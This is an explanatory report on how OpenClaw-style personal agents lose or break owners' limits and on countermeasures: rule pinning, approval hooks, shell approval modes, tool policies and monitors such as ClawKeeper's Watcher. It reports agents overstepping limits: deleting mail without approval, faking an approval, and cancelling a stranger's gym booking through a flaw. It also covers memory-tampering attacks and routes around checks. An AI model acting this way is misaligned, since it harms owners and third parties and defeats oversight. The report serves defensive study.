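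A rule against deleting mail may not fade at the same rate as a rule against bullet points, and Gamage acknowledges that prohibitions with real consequences are untested. The inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that such a prohibition can hold while it remains in the context, though they tested only one model. The instruction not to act stayed in the context for up to 100,000 tokens, and the agent deleted nothing until the harness compacted the conversation.

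A rule can also survive in the wrong form. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines how harnesses assemble the context before each step and distinguishes three failures. The harness may omit the rule. It may keep a weaker version, so that "delete nothing without approval" becomes "be careful when deleting". Or it may keep the words but attach them to the wrong thing. When there are several accounts, as in Yue's case, a summary could keep the approval requirement but apply it to the wrong inbox. Santos-Grueiro found the least evidence for this third failure.

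To see when these failures occur, Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded agent sessions while shrinking the space available for the context. Rules in a protected part of the context survived at every size tested. When the same rules were part of the ordinary task history, the harness dropped or weakened them, or kept them only by exceeding its space limit. The recorded sessions hadn't overflowed in normal use, so this stress test doesn't show how often rules disappear in practice.

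In a further test of 90 trials, Santos-Grueiro found that the model never proposed an unsafe action, and concludes that a missing rule doesn't by itself show that a model will behave unsafely. This is compatible with Chen's 38 per cent, because Chen's final request always called for the forbidden action. An agent that has lost a rule against emailing outsiders will do no harm until it has a reason to email one, whereas an agent sorting an overfull inbox has a reason to delete mail from the start.

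### Constraint pinning

If the harm comes from losing the rule's text, the obvious fix is to preserve it, which Chen calls constraint pinning. The harness copies the rule from the conversation into a separate store and lets compaction summarise the rest. After each summary, it puts the rule back word for word and checks that the new context contains it. The method needs no retraining and no change to the tools.

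In Chen's main test, pinning reduced violations to zero for all seven models. A larger run with five of the models also had no violations, though the margin of error allows a true rate of up to 1.4 per cent. The pinned text averaged about 47 tokens, less than half a per cent of a 10,000-token conversation. The rule also held when Chen pinned it alongside 15 unrelated ones.

A pinned rule could make an agent too cautious, so Chen also tested requests that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague or buying something below the spending limit. Agents completed 99 per cent of these with the rule pinned and 90 per cent with it in its original place in the conversation. Pinning therefore doesn't seem to reduce the useful work an agent does, at least on simple requests. However, a pinned rule is still text, and other text in the context that appears to carry the owner's authority can sometimes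 override it.

The harness can't pin a rule until the rule has been recognised as one. Wang and colleagues used a small model for this. It reads each message from the user and adds any lasting limits to a list, which the harness attaches to every summary. The small model captured more than 90 per cent of the rules in each of the three kinds of conversation they tested. In multiple-choice questions about what to do next, the acting model's rate of following the rules rose from about 54 per cent to between 93 and 96 per cent. Limits on actions, the kind of rule that protects a mailbox, were the hardest to capture, at 88 per cent.

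An instruction like Yue's could be even harder to handle. The small model is prompted to ignore instructions that apply only to the current task and to discard doubtful cases. "Don't action until I tell you to" arguably applies to one job on one inbox, so the model might leave it off the list. Her instruction also stops applying once the owner has approved the deletions. The harness needs a way to take the rule off the list at that point, or the agent will keep asking for approval it already has.

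OpenClaw has a limited form of pinning. A code change titled *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable* lets owners choose which sections of `AGENTS.md` the harness reinserts after a compaction. The documented default is two sections, "Session Startup" and "Red Lines", and an empty list turns the feature off. This protects a standing rule if the owner has put it under one of the chosen headings, but it doesn't protect a limit stated only in the chat, as Yue's was.

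Pinning keeps a rule in the context, but the model may still break it. In another version of the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction. The number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 in 100 to 13 in 100, still well above the zero in Chen's experiment. The tasks may explain some of the difference. Chen's agents made a single decision about a clearly forbidden request, whereas the inbox agent worked through hundreds of messages while the user kept telling it to continue.

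In one of the 13 sessions, the agent wrote something that looked like an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation but called the delete tool in the same step, and it eventually deleted eight emails. The instruction was in the context both times, but nothing outside the model checked for approval, so the harness ran the deletions.

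## Why agents break instructions they can still read

In the inbox experiment, the agent sometimes deleted mail without approval even after the researchers had put the owner's instruction back into the context, so the loss of the instruction can't explain those deletions.

An agent may break a rule that is still in its context because the rule blocks the task, the wording can be read as allowing the action, or other text in the context conflicts with it. In some cases that look like disobedience, the owner never stated the limit. Better wording can fix a vague rule, but it does little when the agent can't finish the task without breaking the rule.

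### When the rule blocks the task

Suppose an owner asks for a restaurant table on Saturday and adds "don't pay a deposit", but every restaurant with a table available requires one. The agent should come back without a booking, even though that leaves the job unfinished.

*ScopeBench* (2026) builds this conflict into computer security tasks. The user gives the agent a goal and sets boundaries, but the agent can reach the goal only by crossing them. Success therefore shows that the agent crossed the boundaries. Because an agent can also cross them and still fail, a second model checks the full record of each run for tool calls outside the boundaries. By this estimate, agents crossed them in 13 to 66 per cent of runs, depending on the agent's model.

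Agents probably break instructions less often on everyday errands than on security tasks, since most errands can be finished within the rules. Security work may also be an unusually hard test, because much of the job is getting past barriers.

Models also exceed limits on how they do a task. *CCTU* (2026) gave models tool-use problems with constraints such as a maximum number of tool calls or required details in the final answer. Every model broke constraints in more than half of the problems, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 87 per cent. Of the resource limits, models most often broke the cap on calls. The researchers suspect that training rewards models for completing a task by trial and error, so they learn to overlook limits on the number of attempts. That would also explain some of the ScopeBench results, though neither test examines training directly.

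In that study, GPT-5.1 kept to limits on particular tools more often when its thinking mode was on, but it also exceeded the overall cap on calls more often, perhaps because it explored more.

Agents sometimes skip a required step. *MANTRA* (2026) tests agents that have to follow written manuals, and 76 per cent of the 10,895 failed checks came from missing tool calls. Models tended to take an action that changes something without first doing the lookup the manual required. A personal agent with the rule "check my calendar before you accept an invitation" could likewise accept without looking. Some breaches were less reckless. In three of the test domains, the forbidden tool that agents called most often was the one that hands the case to a human.

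### When the wording leaves room

Ambiguity lets a model treat a forbidden action as permitted. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often two models made or attempted prohibited transfers under different kinds of pressure. Adding ambiguity raised the rate from 63 to 85 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B and from zero to 76 per cent for Mistral 7B.

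Both models are old, and the effect is probably a different size in the models most owners use. Not every kind of pressure made the results worse. Llama's rate fell to 44 per cent in the scenarios labelled "authority" and to 12 per cent in those labelled "utility".

An owner can remove some ambiguity by replacing "be careful with money" with "ask me before spending more than $50". Other limits are harder to make precise. For example, the rule against being "an asshole" in MJ Rathbun's persona file left the agent to judge whether attacking a named critic counted.

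### The gym booking

Andrew Bird, who runs an AI company in Melbourne, had an OpenClaw agent that managed his email and calendar and booked restaurants. In April 2026 the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, cancelled a stranger's place on the waitlist for a gym class. ABC News in Australia reported the case in August, and many headlines called it a hack.

Bird made at least two requests. ABC's article, which the AI Incident Database excerpts in *Incident 1642*, begins with him asking the agent for a spot in one of the gym's popular morning classes. While working on this request, the agent found that it could book classes months ahead, although the gym's website didn't allow that.

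Bird was fourth on the waitlist for a class and asked whether the agent could improve his position. Reports word his question slightly differently. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) reports that he asked whether the agent could move him higher. Jungco's *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API* (2026) reports that he asked about the top of the list. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a repost of the BBC's report, states that he "wondered" whether it could move him up.

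Bird doesn't ask the agent to cancel anyone's booking in any of these accounts, and he says he never intended that. The agent reported that the gym's system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It added, "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1". The test had worked, so Bird was now third. He asked the agent to reverse the cancellation, but it couldn't. He then had it write a report on the flaw for the gym.

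*When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, a post Bird wrote and later deleted, describes a bot for booking popular classes that "kept going" after it had done its job. The post leaves out his second request, the question about the waitlist. That request makes it look less like the agent strayed on its own. Bird already knew it had got around the booking window when he asked for something else that the gym's normal process wouldn't give him. A model could have inferred from this that he didn't mind bending the gym's rules.

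Still, asking whether something is possible isn't an instruction to do it. Most people would think "don't cancel a stranger's booking" too obvious to write down, so only a general written limit can cover such a case. Under OpenClaw's July template, the agent had to ask before doing anything that "leaves the machine", which on a plain reading includes a cancellation on the gym's server. But Bird had asked the agent to deal with that server, so the rule might not have stopped it.

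The security company Aikido later recreated the situation with a made-up gym, a version of OpenClaw from April and the same model. TechRepublic reports that the agent got around the booking window in nine of ten conversations, in five of them after only the user's first message. In two of the ten, it cancelled another user's reservation. The researchers never told the agent to exploit a flaw, and no attacker was involved.

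The rate of two in ten suggests that Bird's experience was uncommon but not a freak event. Aikido tested one made-up application with the model's extended reasoning switched off, and thought that more reasoning would probably have led to more refusals. Anthropic had already warned of the general tendency in the system card, a report of test results, that it released with Opus 4.6 in February. It said the model could be "overly agentic", taking risky actions without asking first.

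The gym could also have prevented the cancellation. If its server had checked that the person cancelling a reservation was the person who held it, the request would have failed regardless of how the agent interpreted Bird's question.

### When other text contradicts the rule

A rule competes for influence with everything else in the context, including the record of the agent's earlier actions. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether a correct earlier action can mislead an agent. The agent works through a queue of ten items, such as files to clean up, and the seventh is off limits, for instance because it is under a legal hold. The third item resembles the forbidden one but is fine to act on in one version of the queue, and is an ordinary item in the other.

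The correct decision about the seventh item is the same in both queues, but acting correctly on the look-alike can lead the agent to act on the forbidden item as well. This happened even in recently released models. The 13 models tested were all small enough to run on one graphics chip, so larger ones may do better. The prompt also didn't state the rule, so the models had to recognise that a legal hold rules out deletion.

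Something similar could happen in an inbox. After an owner has approved forty deletions of an airline's marketing emails, the airline's next message might be a ticket.

A more serious contradiction comes from text worded as the owner's own preferences or as established fact. Wang and colleagues tested this in *Your Agent, Their Asset* (April 2026) by running OpenClaw on a Mac mini, with access to the computer's files and to real Gmail and Stripe accounts. Stripe was in test mode, so no money moved, and every email went to an address the researchers controlled.

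The team wrote 12 scenarios in which the agent could do serious harm, such as forwarding confidential work emails, refunding all recent payments or permanently deleting mail. A script sent each request through Telegram and checked the outcome independently, for example by confirming a refund with Stripe. The researchers counted an action as harmful only if the agent took it without asking. Refusing, asking for confirmation and stalling all counted as safe.

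The researchers ran each scenario five times on four models, first with the agent's files untouched and then after tampering with them. They added misleading text to the agent's memory or conversation, added misleading text to the files that hold its persona, rules and owner profile, or altered its skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. The table shows how often the agent took the harmful action.

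| Altered part | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched) | 10.0% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 36.7% |
| Memory or conversation | 44.2% | 80.8% | 89.2% | 83.3% |
| Persona, rules and profile | 33.1% | 63.1% | 85.4% | 75.4% |
| Skills | 55.4% | 57.7% | 88.5% | 71.5% |

The untouched rates come from 60 runs per model, so Opus took the harmful action in 6 runs and Gemini in 22. Security researchers chose these scenarios because they were dangerous, and an agent running ordinary errands would face such decisions far less often. The rates measure whether the agent checked with its owner before a risky step, which is a little different from whether it obeyed a particular rule.

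The figures for skills combine two problems. Some altered skills contained only misleading text, and Opus acted on it in 3.3 per cent of runs. Others contained a program that could run without the model reading it, in which case a written limit could not help. With these skills, the harmful action succeeded in every Opus run.

Opus took the harmful action in 80 per cent of runs when the misleading text was stored in `MEMORY.md`, compared with 40 per cent when the text appeared earlier in the same conversation. The researchers infer that agents place a lot of trust in facts from that file. That trust is useful when the file holds a real limit, such as the rule Summer Yue's agent saved after deleting her mail, but it also extends to false entries.

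### What added safety text can do

The team then tried protecting Sonnet 4.5 with three kinds of safety text:

- **Principles in `AGENTS.md`**, such as confirming before acting on external systems and taking extra care with anything irreversible. They included "When in doubt, ask", the sentence that OpenClaw had removed from its default template by November.
- **Facts in `MEMORY.md`**, such as that refunds are irreversible and that permanently deleted email can't be recovered.
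- **A checklist** in the form of a skill called GuardianClaw. Before a consequential action, the agent is supposed to check whether the owner clearly asked for it, whether it can be undone, whether it affects many items at once, whether soft words such as "routine" are hiding its impact, and whether the instruction makes sense coming from its source.

| Text added | Untouched | Memory or conversation | Persona, rules and profile |
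|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% |
| Principles | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% |
| Facts | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% |
| Checklist, installed only | 16.7% | 71.7% | 76.2% |
| Checklist, loaded at the start | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% |

All three texts helped when the files were untouched. Facts did better than principles, but by only three runs in 60. It may be easier for a model to apply "refunds are irreversible" to a refund than to work out what a general principle requires. However, the researchers had written facts that closely matched their scenarios, with lines on passport scans, medical records and refunds. An owner who can't predict the accident would write less relevant facts.

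The checklist worked best by far, but only when a command at the start of each session loaded it. When it was only installed, the agent didn't open it on its own, even before sensitive operations listed in its description. The checklist is itself text, so Wang and colleagues overstate what it does when they describe it as enforcing constraints on actions. The model still has to go through the questions, answer them honestly and stop if an answer shows a problem, and nothing outside the model checks that it has done so.

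The scoring also favours caution. An agent that asked for confirmation before every step would have scored perfectly, so the 1.7 per cent rate doesn't show how many unnecessary questions the checklist would cause in a normal week.

In another test, the researchers told all four models to show the owner any lasting change to their memory or persona files and wait for approval before saving it. On average, the share of tampering attempts that changed the files fell from 87 to 5 per cent. The share of legitimate updates that were saved, such as a contact's details, also fell, from 100 per cent to between 0.5 and 13 per cent depending on the model. The researchers conclude that the models can't tell good changes from bad ones. But the instruction required approval for both, so fewer legitimate updates may have been saved partly because the models obeyed it.

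### How much a better model helps

OpenClaw's developers argue that if the model fails, the owner can choose a better one. In their September 2026 guidance on hostile text, they call the models they recommend "a meaningful mitigation in their own right" and cite a public contest with 272,000 attacks on agents in 41 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0 per cent against Sonnet 4.5, 1.3 per cent against Haiku 4.5 and 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within a family of models, the more capable ones resisted better.

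These models already had successors by September, so a new model may do better than the figures suggest. But the contest counted an attack only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user. It would not count an agent that forwarded a private email and then told its owner, even though the email had been leaked. The guidance also warns that attackers who adapt to a defence have succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, and it still advises hard enforcement for serious risks.

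Ordinary use will test most owners' limits far more often than attacks will, and models differ widely there too. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models in five simulated economic settings. GLM-5 broke rules in 2.7 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 3.5 per cent, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini broke them in 22.3 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B, an older and much smaller model, in 54.6 per cent. The rates combine three conditions that vary the user's intent, so they are only a rough guide to how an agent treats an owner who wants the rule kept. Even so, the worst of these models broke rules about twenty times as often as the best.

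The ranking changes with the type of limit. GLM-5 did best on rules but worst on privacy, with violations in 41.7 per cent of cases. The o3-mini model did best on privacy, at 17.7 per cent, but second worst on rules. The researchers found that some models handled numerical limits well, but that models in general had difficulty with limits that depend on judgement about what to disclose. So a model that reliably keeps to a spending cap may still tell a colleague about the owner's hospital appointment.

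### Small failure rates over many actions

An agent that rarely breaks rules is still likely to break one if it acts often enough. Sorting a large inbox, for example, could easily take 200 actions. If the agent breaks a rule in 0.5 per cent of its actions, and each action is independent of the others, the chance that it completes all 200 without a breach is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The chance of at least one breach is therefore about 63 per cent.

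The 0.5 per cent here is an assumption. The contest figure for Opus 4.5 happens to be the same, but it measures successful attacks rather than mistakes per ordinary action.

Independence between actions is the weaker assumption, because actions in one session share a context. If the model misreads the rule at the start, it will probably misread it again at the next step. A breach also stays in the conversation, where the model can imitate it, as Gamage found with formatting rules. Yue's agent, for example, kept deleting until she killed the process.

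If breaches cluster like this, the chance of at least one in a job is lower than 63 per cent for the same average rate, but a job that goes wrong does more damage. In the most extreme case, the agent breaks its instructions at every step of one job in 200 and at no step of the other 199. The average is still 0.5 per cent per action, but each job has only a 0.5 per cent chance of containing any breach, and the job that goes wrong contains 200.

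The risk also varies between actions. An agent can read a thousand messages without any opportunity to break a rule against deleting mail. But if the mailbox is then full and the agent can't finish the job without deleting something, the chance of a breach at that step could be much higher than 0.5 per cent.

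## Confirmation hooks on tool calls

A confirmation hook pauses a tool call until the owner approves or denies it. Even a model that rarely breaks instructions may break one over a long job, so an owner who can't accept a single wrong email needs something that can stop the call itself.

In OpenClaw, the pause comes from a plugin, an add-on program that runs inside the harness and can attach code to the `before_tool_call` hook. In its late-March notes for version 2026.3.28, OpenClaw (2026) announced `requireApproval`, an option that lets this code hold the call and ask the user. The option has no effect until a plugin uses it, so an owner who updates OpenClaw but installs no such plugin gets no prompts about email.

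### One email, step by step

Suppose an owner asks the agent to sort out a late sofa delivery, and the model decides to write to the shop. It requests a tool, here named `send_email`, and supplies the recipient, subject and body. Before running anything, the harness passes the tool's name and these parameters to the plugin. A plugin that lets family mail through and asks about the rest could work like this:

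```
before each tool call:
    if the tool is not send_email, let the call continue
    if every recipient is on the family list, let it continue
    otherwise, pause the call and ask the owner:
        title:       "Send email"
        details:     who it goes to, and how many people
        choices:     allow once, or deny
        time limit:  2 minutes
```

The shop isn't on the family list, so the harness holds the email and sends the owner an approval prompt. The owner can press a button in OpenClaw's interface or in a supported chat app, or type `/approve` with the request's ID and a decision. If the owner allows the call, the harness sends the email. If the owner denies it, the model receives a result marking the call as denied and can carry on with the rest of the job.

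A plugin can also take into account who started the run. According to OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks*, the harness can supply the sender's identity and whether the sender is the owner. The plugin could then let the owner's requests through and ask for confirmation only when somebody else's message led to the email. If the harness can't identify the sender, it leaves this information out, and the developers recommend that plugins that depend on it block the call.

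### Allow once, allow always or deny

OpenClaw's *Plugin permission requests* describes three possible answers, and the plugin sets which of them are available. Of these, `deny` blocks the call and `allow-once` lets it go ahead.

The third, `allow-always`, covers only the current call by default, despite its name. The harness passes the answer to the plugin, whose author has to write the code that stores it and decide which later calls it covers. For the sofa email, "always" could mean any later message to the shop or any email to anyone. The developers recommend leaving the option out where lasting permission would be unsafe, as the pseudocode above does.

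If the owner doesn't answer within the time limit, the harness blocks the call. The limit is two minutes by default, and a plugin can extend it to at most ten. The harness also blocks the call if no connected app can show the prompt, if someone cancels the run, or if the answer isn't one of those offered. The code still has a setting that would allow a call after a timeout, but the developers have marked it obsolete, and an unanswered request now always fails.

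This is awkward for an agent that checks email overnight. If it tries to send something at 3:00 am, the request will have expired by 3:10. No message goes out without the owner's knowledge, but even an urgent one has to wait until the agent asks again in the morning.

The harness must also ensure that the email it sends is the one the owner approved. Several plugins may inspect the same call, and some may rewrite its parameters, so the harness saves a copy of the parameters when it asks for approval. Plugins that run afterwards can still block the call, but they can't change the recipient.

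Rewrites made before that point could still cause confusion, because each plugin receives the original call without other plugins' changes. If one plugin replaced the shop's address and a second then asked for approval, the prompt could show the old address while the harness saved the new one. This shouldn't affect an owner with only one plugin handling email.

### What the prompt shows

Each prompt has a title of up to 80 characters and a description of up to 512. The plugin can add a set of details for three kinds of action:

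| Action | Details the plugin can supply |
|---|---|
| Message | The service, the number of recipients, up to five of their names or addresses, and whether they are internal or external |
| Payment | The exact amount, the currency, and the payee or payment system |
| Post | Where it will appear, and whether it is public or restricted |

A prompt for an email might begin "Send to 3 recipients via email (external)", followed by two addresses and "+1 more".

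The plugin supplies all of this, and OpenClaw doesn't infer any of it from the text of a message or command. The details are for display only and don't affect whether the harness permits the call. If a plugin labels a public post as restricted, the owner sees the wrong label. The recipient's address should be more reliable if the plugin copies it from the tool call, because the harness will send the email to that same address.

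The message details don't include the text of the message. A plugin can put some of it in the description, but the 512-character limit allows only about 80 words, and the developers advise plugin authors to keep private content out of prompts that may appear in a chat. An owner may therefore approve an email after seeing who will get it but not what it says. Seeing the recipient is enough to catch a message to the wrong person, but it doesn't help much with a limit such as "do not embarrass me".

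The same gap would have mattered in the MJ Rathbun case. A prompt with only the standard details would have shown the operator that the agent was about to publish something, but not that it was an attack on Scott Shambaugh. Even a full preview would have helped only if the operator had read it, and this operator had been telling the agent not to ask.

### Approvals for shell commands

OpenClaw agents do much of their work by running commands on the owner's machine, through a tool named `exec`. These commands have a separate approval system, and OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes its five modes. In `deny` mode, no command runs. In `allowlist` mode, only commands on a list run. In `ask` mode, listed commands run and OpenClaw asks the owner about the others. The `auto` mode works the same way, except that a second model reviews the unlisted commands first. In `full` mode, commands run without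 ordinary approval prompts.

The default for commands on the owner's machine is `full`. The developers introduced this default in early April 2026, days after the approval option for plugins. OpenClaw (2026) called it "YOLO mode" in the notes for version 2026.4.2, and it was still the default in late November. The change came too late to explain what happened to Summer Yue in February, when her agent was evidently already running commands without prompts.

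OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes the lack of prompts as "intentional UX" (user experience) for a single trusted owner, and in the spring OpenClaw advised owners to add approvals only if the threats they faced required them. *Safer Than YOLO* acknowledges that running everything without prompts is too blunt to be the only good choice for everyday use. The developers still kept it as the default, saying that OpenClaw should protect people without taking away their choice.

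This reasoning holds better for hostile people than for mistakes by the model. Yue was the trusted owner of her installation, and the agent still did what she had told it not to do. The developers say that approvals reduce the risk of accidental commands, which exists even when nobody else can reach the agent.

An owner who wants prompts can choose the built-in `cautious` preset. It runs commands on the list, prompts for approval of any others, and blocks those if nobody answers.

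Plugin approvals and shell approvals differ in several ways:

| | Plugin approval | Shell approval |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Tool calls that a plugin chooses to ask about | Commands run on the owner's machine |
| On a new installation | No prompts until a plugin requests them | No prompts until the owner changes the mode |
| After "allow always" | The next call asks again, unless the plugin remembers the answer | The same command can run again in the same folder |
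| If nobody answers | Always blocked | Blocked by default, but the owner can loosen this |
| What can't change after approval | The tool's parameters | The command, its folder and environment, and some of the files it uses |

The two systems also send their prompts separately. An owner who has set up forwarding to a chat app for shell approvals still has to set it up for plugin approvals.

Shell approvals need extra protection because a command often names a file, and the file's contents can change while the owner is deciding. If the owner approves `python3 tidy.py`, the harness checks that `tidy.py` hasn't changed before running it. If it can't identify exactly one file to check for a command of this kind, it refuses to run the command even with the owner's approval. OpenClaw warns that even an unchanged script can behave differently if other software it relies on has changed.

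Choosing "allow always" for a command permits only that command with exactly the same arguments, so allowing a search for mail from one person doesn't allow a search for mail from another. An owner sorting a large inbox would see a lot of prompts. The owner can write a broader rule by hand, but a rule that allows the whole mail program would allow deletions as well as searches.

An agent that can control the screen might try to approve its own request. On a Mac, OpenClaw keeps its approval panels out of the screenshots its own tools take and blocks its built-in mouse and keyboard control while a request is pending. The developers warn that these safeguards don't cover browser automation or other companies' automation tools on the same machine.

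### When another model reviews the command

The `auto` mode reduces prompts by giving some decisions to a reviewing model. When a command isn't on the list, the harness sends the reviewer the command and its arguments, the folder, the names of environment variables (settings that programs can read), the machine the command would run on, and an automatic analysis of it. As first announced, the reviewer could allow a single low-risk command or pass the decision to the owner. By November it could also allow medium-risk commands, or deny a command and give the agent a reason.

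The owner can use a different model for reviews than for the agent itself. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends `auto` for coding agents that need access to the machine, because the owner doesn't have to deal with every unlisted command.

The reviewer may have less information than the agent about what the owner wants. The announced list of its inputs doesn't include the conversation, so a reviewer given only those inputs wouldn't have Yue's request to approve deletions first. It might still classify a bulk deletion as risky enough to require confirmation. But it could classify moving a single old newsletter to the bin as harmless and allow that command hundreds of times.

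### Complete mediation and the Yue case

A check protects an action only if every route to that action passes through it. In computer security, this requirement is called complete mediation.

In the screenshot that Willison describes, the actions of Yue's agent are labeled "Exec" and include commands such as `gog gmail search 'in:inbox' --max 20 -a`. The program `gog` works with Gmail from the command line. The harness therefore received a call to `exec`, with the mail command as text in its parameters.

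A plugin that required confirmation before every call to a tool named `delete_email` would have let the command run, because the tool being called was `exec`.

The same problem affects rules about which tools an agent may use. As OpenClaw's *Policy as code* explains, these rules filter tools by name, not by what the tools do. If the owner blocks the file-writing tool but allows `exec`, the agent can still write files with a shell command.

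Yue could have closed the shell route by requiring approval for every `exec` call, and OpenClaw's developers provide a short hook that does this. The hook would have paused the deletions for approval, but it would also have paused every search. Some of the prompts would also have been hard to judge. Yue's agent planned to delete in a loop, and approving one command that contains a loop can authorise hundreds of deletions. The owner would have to notice the loop in shell code, possibly on a phone.

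A narrower plugin could search the text of each command for `gog gmail` and words such as "trash" or "delete". This would have caught a straightforward deletion, but the agent could write a script that contacts Gmail and then run it under another name. It could do this without intending to evade the check, because a model that receives a denied result may look for another way to finish the job.

Besides using the shell, the agent can delete mail by clicking in a browser it controls if the owner is signed in to Gmail there. It can also send messages through the browser or through OpenClaw's own message tool, so a plugin that guards sending needs to cover both.

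Another approach puts the check at a point that several routes share. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Lets a Human Operator Approve Every Network Request* (2026) describes NemoClaw, the company's software for running OpenClaw agents under tighter control. When the agent tries to connect to a server that isn't on an approved list, NemoClaw holds the connection until a person allows or denies it. A plugin, a script and a command-line program all need the network to reach Gmail, so renaming a script wouldn't get around the check.

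However, the network check shows the person only which server the agent wants to reach, and the agent may contact the same server to read mail as to delete it. Once the owner has approved Gmail so that the agent can read the inbox, the check can't stop deletions. The hook on the email tool receives more information about the action, but the network check covers more routes, so an owner could reasonably use both.

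### ClawKeeper's three layers

*ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines written and enforced limits in a security package for OpenClaw. The package's three layers are instructions for the agent, a plugin inside the harness, and a separate agent called the Watcher.

The instruction layer consists of safety rules in text files, with scripts for regular security scans. In one example, the agent refuses to send login details to an outside contact through Feishu, a workplace chat app. This layer is easy to change, but it works only if the model follows the rules.

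The plugin layer records what the agent does, looks for unsafe settings, and checks whether anyone has changed important files such as `AGENTS.md` and `SOUL.md`. It also adds safety rules to `AGENTS.md`, so part of it works as a written limit. In the researchers' main before-and-after example, the agent prints passwords from a file of notes, then leaves them out once the plugin is installed. The researchers present this as evidence for the plugin, but they attribute the improvement mainly to the added rules, so the example shows a model following written instructions.

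The Watcher is a second copy of OpenClaw that receives a live record of the first agent's conversation and tool calls instead of working on the owner's tasks. It can make the first agent stop, or pause and ask the user. In the examples, it asks for confirmation before the agent runs a dangerous command decoded from scrambled text. It also steps in when the agent makes too many tool calls in one turn, and it stops an agent that has been told to keep retrying a command after a permission error.

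A limit on the number of tool calls might have interrupted Yue's agent, since the Watcher monitors the whole session and not just calls to an email tool. But whether the limit was reached would have depended on the threshold, and a command containing a loop counts as one call.

Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker can't switch off the Watcher by giving instructions to the first agent, because the Watcher runs as a separate process. That is an advantage over a plugin, which the first agent may be able to remove. But the Watcher gets its information from plugins inside the first agent. If the agent removed or disabled those, the Watcher would still be running but could no longer see what the agent was doing.

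The Watcher uses about as many resources as a second OpenClaw agent when it runs on the owner's machine. Running it on a remote server puts no extra load on the machine, but the owner has to send records of private sessions to that server.

The ClawKeeper paper reports a test of the tool against 140 attacks, 20 in each of seven categories, including hidden instructions, leaked passwords and dangerous commands. Two people judged whether the defence had worked in each run. ClawKeeper stopped 17 or 18 of the 20 attacks in every category. The best competing tool stopped 9 to 14, depending on the category, although none of the competing tools was designed to cover all seven.

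These results are for the whole package, so they don't show how much each layer contributed. The researchers rank the Watcher as the safest layer and the instructions as the weakest, but they support the ranking mainly with arguments and worked examples. They did test whether the Watcher improves with experience, and its success rate rose from about 90 to 95 per cent after it processed 100 attacks.

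Every test case was an attack, which is the larger gap for an owner worried about mistakes. The study included no ordinary tasks, so it doesn't show how often ClawKeeper would interrupt harmless work. It also didn't test a case like Yue's, where the request was innocent and the agent lost track of a personal limit.

### Confirmation in Claude and Codex

OpenClaw can run Claude Code or Codex, and their approval settings then interact with OpenClaw's. When OpenClaw manages a Claude Code session, OpenClaw's command policy takes priority, so an owner who has left OpenClaw in `full` mode shouldn't count on Claude Code's usual prompts to catch a bad command.

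With Codex, the main risk is an approval that covers too much. Codex can use third-party tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to AI models. If the owner chooses "Allow Always" for one of these tools, OpenClaw can save a lasting permission for that agent to use the tool with any arguments. For an email tool, one tap could let the agent send any later message to any recipient. The similarly named "allow always" option for shell commands is far narrower.

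Egbon (2026), in *Claude Can Help Manage Your Email Inbox*, advises people who connect Claude to their inbox not to give it too much power, and warns that letting it send emails without approval could create problems.

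## Tool permissions, account credentials and sending caps

An owner who doesn't want to answer approval prompts can remove the agent's ability to take the action at all. An agent with no tool for sending email, or with read-only access to the mailbox, can't email a stranger, so the owner has no request to approve.

### Allow and deny lists

A tool policy is the harness's list of tools an agent may or may not use. The owner first chooses a profile, according to OpenClaw's *Configuration — tool policy*. The `minimal` profile allows little beyond a status check and some maintenance actions, `messaging` adds tools for sending messages, `coding` has tools for files, commands and the web, and `full` filters nothing. If the owner sets no profile, the harness leaves the core tools unfiltered too.

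An allow list and a deny list then adjust the profile. If a tool is on both, the deny list wins. An owner who wants an agent to read Outlook mail and work with files, but not to send mail or run commands, might write:

```
tools: {
  profile: "coding",
  deny: ["group:runtime", "cron", "outlook__send_mail"]
}
```

The first entry removes the tools that run commands. The second removes the scheduler, because a scheduled job can also run a command. The owner needs the third because the `coding` profile automatically includes tools from any connected MCP server, and an MCP server for mail usually has a tool for sending it.

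A deny entry can cover less than its name suggests. In OpenClaw, allowing `write` also allows `apply_patch`, another tool that changes files, but denying `write` leaves `apply_patch` available. Denying the whole file group blocks both, but also stops the agent from reading files.

Deny lists also go out of date. With a deny list, the harness allows any tool the owner didn't name, including tools added in later updates. OpenClaw's tool for inspecting images is now called `view_image`, and owners whose lists still contain the old name, `image`, have to run a repair command. An allow list is safer here because a new or renamed tool stays unavailable until the owner adds it.

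The owner can also set a different policy for each AI model. This would suit someone who uses a cheap model for routine jobs, because smaller models tend to break written limits more often.

### Hiding a tool and blocking a call

According to OpenClaw's *Tools*, a page from early 2026, OpenClaw's harness doesn't send denied tools to the model's provider, so the model can't see them. If a tool is only blocked, the model can still see it and request it.

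Hiding a tool works well when the owner never wants it used. The model doesn't waste steps on calls that will fail, and the tool's definition takes up no space in the context. But the model gets no explanation, so it may look for another way to do the job or tell the owner that, for example, email isn't set up.

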